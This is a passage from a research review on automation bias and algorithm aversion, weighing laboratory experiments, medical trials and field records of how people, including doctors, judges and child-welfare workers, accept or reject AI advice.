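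| Third experiment | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Payment reduced the number of questions on which people asked the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, but they still seldom answered "I don't know." At these rates, the average paid participant would lose about 36 cents over six questions with the AI available and about 3 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when the AI was available, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments that tested it. The AI had a large effect on how often people gave this answer, whether or not they were paid, and the effect of payment was small.

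### Which findings survive the main objections

One objection to these experiments is that their machines fail far more often than a useful system would.

| Experiment | Share of machine output that was wrong or missing | Result without the machine | Result when the machine failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues, students | 12% of events | 3% of events missed | 41% of unannounced events missed |
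| Shaw and Nave, first experiment, laboratory participants | About half | 46% correct | 32% correct |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, online participants without payment | Nearly all | 28% correct | 9% correct |
| Beck and colleagues, online participants | 4 of the 7 scored figures | Not tested | 69% of errors involving reporting rules accepted |

High error rates inflate the total harm, so the total from one of these experiments is a poor guide to the harm from a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases. High error rates may also make people more likely to catch any single error. People who rarely see a machine fail have less reason to check it, and the 1993 monitoring experiment suggests that steady performance makes failures harder to notice. The chatbot experiments do not settle this, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know"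 to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

Participants also had little to lose. Students took part for course credit and online participants for small payments, so some may not have cared enough to check. Money made participants more careful in the experiments of Shaw and Nave and of Marcoccia and colleagues, but most of the effect remained. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference in the emissions task. Missing out on any of these rewards is far less serious than an aircraft crash or a failed research project. The pilots had professional habits to draw on, but they too had little to lose in a simulator.

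More seriously, many participants could not have known how often the machine was wrong. People answering the film questions had no information about the model's record on such questions, and their experience with chatbots could reasonably have led them to expect good answers. Newer models that the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest question. Following the advice was therefore not clearly irrational by the standard that Hullman and colleagues set for calling a decision biased. The same applies to the face task, where participants did not know that the guidance was no better than chance. In the emissions task, three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more suspicious later, but nobody told them that those suggestions were wrong.

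This objection applies least to the experiment by Skitka and colleagues. The students knew that the aid could fail and their instruments could not, so a lack of information does not explain their errors.

Some of Shaw and Nave's results also hold. In their third experiment, people learned after every problem whether they had been right, and they still followed more than half of the wrong answers they received. Because assignment was random, we can conclude that wrong answers from a chatbot lowered accuracy, whether or not it was reasonable to follow them. The same is true of the film questions. It is much less certain how often this happens with a good system, or whether people with professional knowledge of a subject would catch the errors that students and online participants accept.

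## Laboratory experiments on algorithm aversion

Experiments on algorithm aversion have mostly tested students and people recruited online. Some found that people avoid an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative, and others found that people prefer an algorithm's advice to the same advice from a person. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in what people could use instead of the algorithm and in how much they had seen of its errors.

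### Choosing a forecaster after seeing its errors

In the first of their five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues gave the business-degree task to 361 people in a university laboratory. Participants read real data on past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile among classmates. They also learned that analysts had built a statistical model from the same kinds of data.

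The researchers varied what participants saw before choosing whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Some participants compared their own forecasts with the true results in 15 practice cases. Others saw the model's forecasts, or both sets of forecasts, alongside the true results. A control group had no practice.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, although it was the better forecaster. This was true even of the group that saw both sets of forecasts, though 83% of them, across the studies, saw the model do better.

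The effect also appeared in a second task, in which 410 and later 1,036 online participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors were almost twice as large as the model's in this task, compared with 15–29% larger in the student task. The result was the same in another study, where 354 laboratory participants chose between the model's forecasts and an earlier participant's, so people were not only defending their own judgment.

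Seeing mistakes reduced people's confidence in human forecasters less than it reduced their confidence in models. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 without practice and 2.49 among people who had seen only its forecasts. People made larger errors than the model, yet confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

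Some of the lost confidence in the model was reasonable. Its forecasts of student success missed by about 23 percentiles on average. If the true percentiles were evenly spread, always guessing 50 would have missed by 25, slightly worse than the model but better than the participants, who missed by about 27. People who saw only the model's results learned that it was a weak forecaster and had no evidence that they would do worse, but most people who saw both sets of forecasts did have that evidence. The airline model was much better than a simple guess. It missed by about 4 places, compared with about 8 for the participants and 12.5 for always guessing the middle rank.

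### Giving an algorithm's advice more weight

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of algorithm aversion. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Some read that the advice was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true. The experiment measured the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them. It averaged 0.45 for people told the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 for those told it came from earlier participants.

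The result was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). The advice was identical, so the label must have caused the difference. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of decision-making, to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

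People can favour an algorithm over a human adviser and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, 671 participants knew that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people and that the human advice came from one person. They gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person a weight of 0.24. By the standard that Logg and colleagues apply, the best weights would have been about 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person. Participants therefore underweighted both kinds of advice, and the algorithm's by more.

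### Why the results differ

Participants in *Algorithm appreciation* never learned how accurate the algorithm was. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model's forecasts either preferred the model or had no clear preference. Both sets of results are consistent with people expecting an algorithm to perform well and losing confidence once they see it err.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 online participants, none of whom saw any past forecasts. When participants chose which estimate would determine their pay, 88% of one group chose the algorithm's over another participant's, and 66% of the other group chose it over their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's.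 Some apparent algorithm aversion may therefore be overconfidence, which would also make people reject good advice from a colleague.

Expertise may make people less open to any advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals. One question was the photograph task, one was about car sales, and two were about international politics. The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to either source. Among people who received algorithmic advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the online participants.

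That accuracy result is based on three forecasts, and in one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened. The professionals were not averse to algorithms specifically, because they discounted human advice too. They still resemble scientists more than the other participants do, since some of the questions fell within their own field. A scientist who ignores a model may be just as unwilling to take advice from another scientist.

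| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Had people seen the algorithm err? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, student task | Own forecasts | Some had | People who had seen it err chose it less often |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, student task | Another participant's forecasts | Some had | People who had seen it err chose it less often |
| Logg and colleagues, photograph task | Other people's average estimate | No | Weight of 0.45 on the algorithm and 0.30 on people |
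| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Another participant's estimate | No | 88% chose the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Own estimate | No | 66% chose the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, security professionals | Advice from other people | No | Little weight on either source |

### Proposed causes of aversion

Overconfidence cannot explain why people choose a stranger's forecasts over a model's. Researchers have proposed several other causes, and more than one may apply in the same experiment.

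#### Expecting too much accuracy

People may expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect and reject it when it is not. In the larger airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people without practice overestimated both the model and themselves. They expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right and expected to get about 17 right themselves, but the model got 6 and participants got about 2. Estimates for the model were half as high among people who had seen its forecasts, as were people's estimates for themselves among those who had seen their own results.

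People also still thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, so hoping for perfection from a human does not explain why they rejected it.

Another version of this explanation is that people compare an algorithm with a target when they should compare it with the alternative. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes a study in which participants chose human forecasting even though they believed the algorithm would outperform them. They had learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal, although their own forecasts were even less likely to reach it. They seem to have treated human judgment as the default, to be replaced only if the algorithm was good enough.

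#### Preferring a method with variable results

Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed a different cause in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Missing by 5 feels much worse than being exactly right, but missing by 25 feels only slightly worse than missing by 20. People with this attitude will accept some very bad forecasts for a better chance of an excellent one.

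Suppose an algorithm always misses by 10 points, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and misses by 24 points the other half. The human's average error is 12 points, so the algorithm is more accurate on average. But if displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm causes 3.2 units of displeasure every time, while the human causes 2.4 on average. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people prefer the more variable human forecasts especially when outcomes are uncertain. In such settings, even the best possible algorithm will rarely be exactly right.

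This preference is a mistake if the aim is to keep the average error small, but it can be sensible for a chemist who needs one excellent compound and can discard the failures. In the 2015 student task, participants were rewarded only for forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth, which favours a method that is sometimes very accurate. Even so, the model would have earned them $1.78 on average in the first study, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

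#### The type of task

People may trust algorithms with numbers and facts but not with matters of taste or feeling. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments on this idea with more than 56,000 participants. In one, they placed Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, the click rate was 2.1% for the human and 0.5% for the algorithm. For financial advice, it was 1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm.

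People's reliance on an algorithm can depend more on how they think about a task than on the task's content. In another experiment, participants could rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Average reliance was 0.41 among people who read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, but 0.22 among those who read that prices depend on feelings and intuition. The gap shrank from 0.19 to 0.04 when people also read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes a similar result for dating, in which an advertisement for an algorithm's advice drew more clicks when it also said that objective data are the best basis for choosing whom to date.

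The click rates show which service attracted more interest, but nobody knows whether the algorithm's dating advice would have been better, so ignoring its advertisement was not clearly a mistake. Romance also does not always produce aversion. Participants in *Algorithm appreciation* gave more weight to an algorithm when they predicted attraction between strangers, although people who click on a dating advertisement want advice about their own lives.

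#### Feeling like a unique case

Chiara Longoni and colleagues proposed in 2019 that patients resist medical AI because they see themselves as unique and doubt that a machine can take their uniqueness into account. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite that work as evidence that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions. Jackson Lu of MIT similarly says in *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people want a doctor or a recruiter who can see how they differ from others, and feel that AI cannot grasp their situation even if it has been trained on a lot of data.

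The 2015 studies partly test this idea. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare human forecasters with the model on several abilities. Participants thought humans were better at treating each student individually, but not at treating each US state individually. If a wish for individual treatment were the main cause, seeing the model err should have mattered only in the student task, but it mattered in both tasks. The wish may be stronger when the decision is about oneself, as it is for a patient, but a chemist who rejects a prediction about a molecule is unlikely to have this motive.

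#### Losing control

People may resist giving up a decision completely. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper from Dietvorst's group, reports that people used an imperfect algorithm more often when they could adjust its forecasts slightly. People's preference for their own estimates in the airline task also fits this explanation, although overconfidence would produce the same pattern. But a desire for control cannot explain why people who saw the model err chose another participant's forecasts, because they had no control over those either.

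### When aversion and appreciation appear

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not seem to need a personal approach. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

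MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They prefer humans for diagnosing skin cancer, which seems personal, and for running an experiment with human participants. The experiment may not need a personal approach, but people did not regard AI as competent to run it.

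Results vary widely around these averages. Even where both conditions hold, Qin and colleagues estimate, after removing eight outliers, that 80% of comparable studies would find an effect between a preference for humans of 0.14 and a preference for AI of 0.67. They also found that whether a task was analytical or emotional did not predict when people prefer AI. For analytical tasks that needed no personal approach, people still preferred humans by 0.20. This counts against the idea that people trust machines with analysis and humans with feelings, although analytical tasks are not quite the same as the objective tasks that Castelo and colleagues studied.

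Coders, not participants, judged how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was. The coders probably shared many of the participants' assumptions about AI, so the analysis shows that preferences follow common beliefs about what AI can do, but not whether those beliefs are correct. If AI is worse at a task, preferring a human is sensible. The 0.50 figure therefore measures how much people preferred humans in these settings, and only an unknown part of it is algorithm aversion.

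In a separate analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a smaller average aversion to AI among consumers, of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this aversion depends strongly on the context and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

### Disliking the label and rejecting useful advice

Much of this research measures attitudes to AI, which may not predict whether people use its advice. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) distinguishes between preferring a human to an algorithm that performs better and a "softer" aversion, in which people prefer humans in the abstract without clear evidence about performance. Only the first necessarily leads to worse decisions. A scientist might rate an abstract lower after learning that AI wrote it, but still act on a model's prediction when the evidence supports it.

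Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, gives a mathematical account of why people might rate an AI's answer below an identical answer from a human. They may believe that AI is usually less accurate, or they may dislike relying on it whatever its accuracy. In a simplified form, the model is:

rating gap = *w* × (expected human quality − expected AI quality) + extra dislike of AI

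Here *w* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that people put on their expectations of the source rather than on what they can see in the answer. Suppose a reader expects a quality of 70 out of 100 from economists and 60 from chatbots, and takes 3 more points off a chatbot's answer because they dislike AI. If the answer is hard to judge and *w* is 0.8, the gap is 0.8 × 10 + 3 = 11 points. If the answer is easy to judge and *w* is 0.1, the gap is 4 points. If a gap remains no matter how easy the answer is to judge, that suggests dislike.

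Antoniou, an economist at the University of Cyprus, tested the model in March 2025 with 349 online participants in the UK. They judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct and received 50 pence for each right judgment. All groups saw the same answers, but some participants believed that economists had given them, some believed that AI chatbots had, and some had no information about the source.

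Antoniou preregistered (publicly recorded in advance) the prediction that people would accept fewer answers from AI than from humans on questions that call for judgment. The experiment showed no clear difference. On questions with mathematical answers, people accepted human and AI answers at similar enough rates to meet a preregistered standard of equivalence.

However, that standard was loose enough to allow acceptance rates to differ by almost 15 percentage points. The experiment was also small, with about 68 people for each combination of source and question type. If the true aversion were 0.21 standard deviations, the average that Zehnle and colleagues found, a comparison of groups that size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The result is good evidence against a large aversion to AI answers in this setting, but not against a small one.

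Antoniou also cites earlier experiments that found little or no aversion. Germann and Merkle (2023) found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm to handle their investments cared mainly about returns. Buchanan and Hickman (2024) found that readers who knew whether a human or an AI had written a text were equally sceptical of both.

### Whether LLMs have weakened aversion

Most of the evidence on aversion predates the common use of LLMs. The newest articles in the analysis by Qin and colleagues date from 2022, so their estimate of 0.50 may be too high for people who now use chatbots regularly. Across two decades of experiments, Zehnle and colleagues found that negative responses to AI have weakened, particularly in people's judgments of its abilities, and that aversion was lower in studies with more realistic methods. But researchers have studied different systems and tasks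 over the years, so the trend does not show that the same people would now respond differently to the same algorithm.

The results for chatbots also look different from those of the 2015 studies, in which people turned away from the model in general. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback and rewards instead made people more selective about when to follow a chatbot that was often wrong.

The difference in results may come from the task rather than from familiarity with LLMs. Shaw and Nave's participants could judge each answer separately, whereas the participants in 2015 had to choose one forecaster for a whole series of cases or for a case they had not yet seen. People may now expect more from AI but still forgive its errors less readily than a person's. Antoniou's experiment cannot settle this, because participants received no feedback on the answers until the end. A more direct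 test would be to repeat the 2015 choice with people who use LLMs every day, after showing some of them the model's mistakes.

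## Trials with doctors and records of systems in use

Most of the evidence on how trained experts use AI comes from medicine. Doctors are more like scientists than students or online participants are, because they know their subject and can often compare an AI's output with the original image or test result. Some researchers have given doctors advice containing deliberate errors. Others have studied what doctors, child-welfare workers and judges did with systems in everyday use.

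### Wrong suggestions about medical images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

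| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the journal's publisher. They still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

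Readers also failed to benefit from some of the correct suggestions. At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers would get about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right and very experienced readers about 71%. The inexperienced readers would have done better by copying every suggestion, which would have scored 70%.

The experiment included no readings without AI, so the table does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If a reader would have been right 60% of the time alone, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 20 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 40. If the 12 mammograms were unusually hard, the harm was smaller, because readers would have made more errors on them even without AI.

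In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, in the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. The false alarms clearly changed the inexperienced readers' judgments, but each experience group had only three readers, so one unusually careful or careless person could have shifted its results considerably.

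### Wrong advice from a language model

Written explanations from an LLM may be harder to dismiss than a category or a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using LLMs and evaluating their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions and conventional resources. Half of the physicians were offered the model's unaltered suggestions, and the other half were offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

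Physicians averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with the unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all of the difference came from the three cases with flawed suggestions, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants chose to consult the model, so the difference was probably larger for physicians who read the errors.

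This trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the lack of help from correct ones. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis anyway is not harmed by a wrong suggestion, but still scores lower than one who read the correct suggestion. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not prevent the errors, but it cannot show whether training reduced them.

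*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 223 health professionals took part in a diagnostic simulation. Wrong AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

### How many errors the advice causes

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which tested 28 experts, found an automation bias rate of about 7%. This is much lower than the figure from the mammography experiment because it counts only cases in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct first answer. Earlier medical studies that used similar measures found rates of 6% to 11%. In the pathology experiment, the AI improved the experts' accuracy overall.

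Half of the tissue images came with a time limit. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time.

Rosbach and colleagues also tested for anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have seen. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Giving good independent advice about half the weight is sensible, and relying more on the AI when there is little time to look at the image may be too, although Rosbach and colleagues treat this influence as a bias. The larger errors under time pressure are better evidence of a problem, because they show that experts relied on the AI when it was wrong.

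*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly selected group of these, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses based on the conversation so far. In the others, the assistant ran with its suggestions hidden. The researchers could then separate the AI's influence from coincidence by counting how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without seeing it.

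When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8% where the doctor could not. Counting matches only in the assisted consultations would therefore have greatly exaggerated over-reliance. The 17-point difference implies that seeing the wrong suggestion led about 28% of the doctors who would otherwise have disagreed with it to adopt it. However, the result is statistically inconclusive, and seeing the suggestion may have had no effect.

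The assistant's benefit was clearer, as doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The researchers had chosen difficult cases and barred doctors from using reference works, so the assistant may add less in an ordinary clinic. At least one author listed an affiliation with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

### Doctors who give AI too little weight

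Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that doctors underused the predictions of a real AI. Their study kept the AI's natural mix of right and wrong predictions, whereas experiments with planted errors are designed to detect over-reliance. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. For each patient, a radiologist saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI gave a probability for each possible disease, and the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five highly experienced chest radiologists.

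The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though their own probabilities moved towards those predictions. Seeing the predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray. In a simplified form, a radiologist who makes both mistakes reasons as follows:

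odds of disease = initial odds × strength of own evidence × (strength of AI's evidence)^*w*

Here *w* is the weight on the AI, and a value below 1 represents automation neglect. Suppose the initial odds of disease are even, and a radiologist judges that a shadow on the X-ray triples them. The AI's prediction alone would also triple the odds. If the shadow and the prediction were independent evidence, the odds would be 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of disease. But if the AI has only detected the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing, and the odds should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. In that case, a radiologist who sets *w* at one half and assumes independence gets odds of about 5.2 to 1, or 84%, so the AI's prediction makes the radiologist too confident even though it is heavily discounted.

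In the paper's mathematical model, double counting can make a radiologist worse, but automation neglect alone cannot, because giving good evidence even a little weight helps. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that as long as radiologists make these mistakes, a hospital would do best to give most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI.

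*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which people also gave AI recommendations too little weight. They gave the recommendations more weight the more accurate they believed the AI to be. Neither experiment establishes algorithm aversion, because participants did not receive equally good advice from a human.

#### Scoring below the model alone

In an early and much-cited trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis by Sánchez (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 may have rejected good answers, or asked poor questions and never received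 good answers.

Doctors using AI have done better in later trials. Cusacovich and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks. They also cite more recent evidence that the gains may depend on training or on a workflow designed for collaboration. The doctors in their own study also improved with the assistant.

Despite these results, doctors may still not be using AI as well as they could. Medical Economics reports a prediction from an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* that AI alone will outperform doctors with AI wherever AI is consistently better than doctors alone. The trials by Goh, Qazi and Cusacovich and their colleagues also used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which current models have long surpassed. With a better model, doctors have fewer wrong answers to accept, but they are more likely to be mistaken each time they reject one of its answers.

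### What planted errors and field records can show

Researchers who plant an error in an AI's advice know which advice is wrong and can show the same error to many people. If they choose at random who sees it, they can also measure how many mistakes it causes. Records from a working hospital seldom allow this, because errors may be rare, the true diagnosis may never be established, and nobody knows what the doctor would have decided without the AI.

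But an experiment with planted errors cannot show how often such errors occur in practice, and the doctors in these experiments knew that no patient would be harmed. Field records show how people act when the consequences are real and how their behaviour changes over months or years.

Large randomized trials in ordinary care can show the total effect of introducing an AI, including the harm from any automation bias. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). So even if readers missed some cancers by relying on the AI, the new procedure did not miss more overall.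 The trial does not show how many of the cancers missed with AI support a reader would have caught without it.

### Records from hospitals

Radiologists in one US hospital system accepted an AI tool's alerts more often as they gained experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as the hospitals introduced the tool, which detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over the whole period, they agreed with 84% of the tool's alerts and 97% of its negative results. The radiologists rejected 30% of its alerts at first, but only 12% by the second year.

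The radiologists may have been too sceptical at first and then learned that the tool was good, or they may have become complacent. Rejection rates look the same in both cases, so finding out which happened would require knowing the patients' true condition.

When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Many of these overrides may therefore have been wrong, but a clot can also dissolve during treatment, and the figure covers only patients who had another scan.

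#### A chatbot that interviewed patients first

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), Tao, Zhou and their colleagues looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to go straight to the consultation. The chatbot took a history, proposed diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the doctor. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average when patients had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes when they had not used it.

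If doctors were adopting the chatbot's conclusions, their notes on patients who had used it might differ from notes on patients who had not. Tao and colleagues used a classifier to try to tell the two sets of notes apart, but it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in any of five areas, including diagnoses, tests and treatment plans. They regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's output.

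The data don't fully support that conclusion. A doctor who copies a correct diagnosis writes the same note as a doctor who works it out, so if the chatbot was usually right, the notes could fail to reveal widespread copying. The notes agreed with the chatbot's diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. Disagreement ranged from 2.8% to 5.7% across the areas compared, and in the remaining cases the doctors had left that part of the notes blank. Where a comparison was possible, notes and reports agreed more than 90% of the time.

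The doctors' comments suggest the chatbot had some influence. Of the 72 who rated it useful or very useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as a valuable feature. The trial is good evidence against a large overall shift in what doctors decided, but it cannot show how they handled individual wrong reports, because nobody planted errors in the reports.

### Overriding risk scores

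A software fault in Pennsylvania created conditions much like those of a planted-error experiment. Allegheny County gives the workers on its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. For some high-risk cases, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. The fault fed wrong data into the tool, making some scores too high and others too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in records covering 11,802 calls.

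The workers used the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have placed in the high-risk group, and afterwards they investigated 71% of the cases in that group. But they did not follow it blindly, since they investigated 66% of all cases it displayed as high-risk, compared with 57% of those it displayed as high-risk only because of the fault.

The workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families judged that services were needed in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Their judgments support the workers' choices with evidence other than the score.

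Workers did not have to notice the fault to do this. They heard each call and could look up the county's records, which still held the correct data, so their judgment drew on facts missing from the faulty score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this access helped, as did the workers' experience of making such decisions before the tool existed. They leave open whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. Most errors in the scores were also small, and workers were less successful with scores that were too high, except in the top range.

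#### Judges and bail

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in a US city and found that judges who overrode an algorithm did worse. Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the paper developed statistical methods to deal with this gap.

One study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Most judges would have made better decisions by overriding less often, but a rule against overrides would also have prevented the good overrides.

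The hotline workers in Allegheny County had correct data and were compared with a score that a fault had corrupted, whereas the judges were compared with an algorithm that was working as intended. The hotline records show that people with their own information can limit the damage from a malfunction, but they don't show that overrides improve on a sound model.

### How far expertise protects

Experience seems to protect people from some wrong advice without making them reject good advice. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and did at least as well when it was right. General distrust of the AI would have lowered their accuracy when its suggestions were correct. The aneurysm experiment's results on false alarms support the same conclusion. But the most experienced groups in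 the two experiments had only eight people in total.

In the pathology experiment, experts with more experience or more confidence in their own estimates relied less on the AI. Relying less on it helps only if the advice they reject is mostly wrong. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave too little weight to an AI that was better than most of them, even though they were all professionals. The judges were professionals too. Experts may be better than novices at recognising a bad suggestion but no better at recognising when a model's judgment is superior to their own.

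Experts also differ from one another in how they treat an AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that, among qualified radiologists in the same hospital system, some rejected half of the tool's alerts while others accepted nearly all of them. These radiologists cannot all have been relying on the tool to the right degree, unless their patients or skills differed greatly.

How well scientists can catch an AI's errors depends largely on whether their expertise lets them check the result independently. A radiologist can look at the image again and may see that a suggestion is wrong, but even an experienced chemist cannot tell by looking at a compound whether it will bind to a protein. Experience may help the chemist reject a prediction that conflicts with known chemistry, but it is less likely to help with a plausible prediction that is false.

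### Loss of skill

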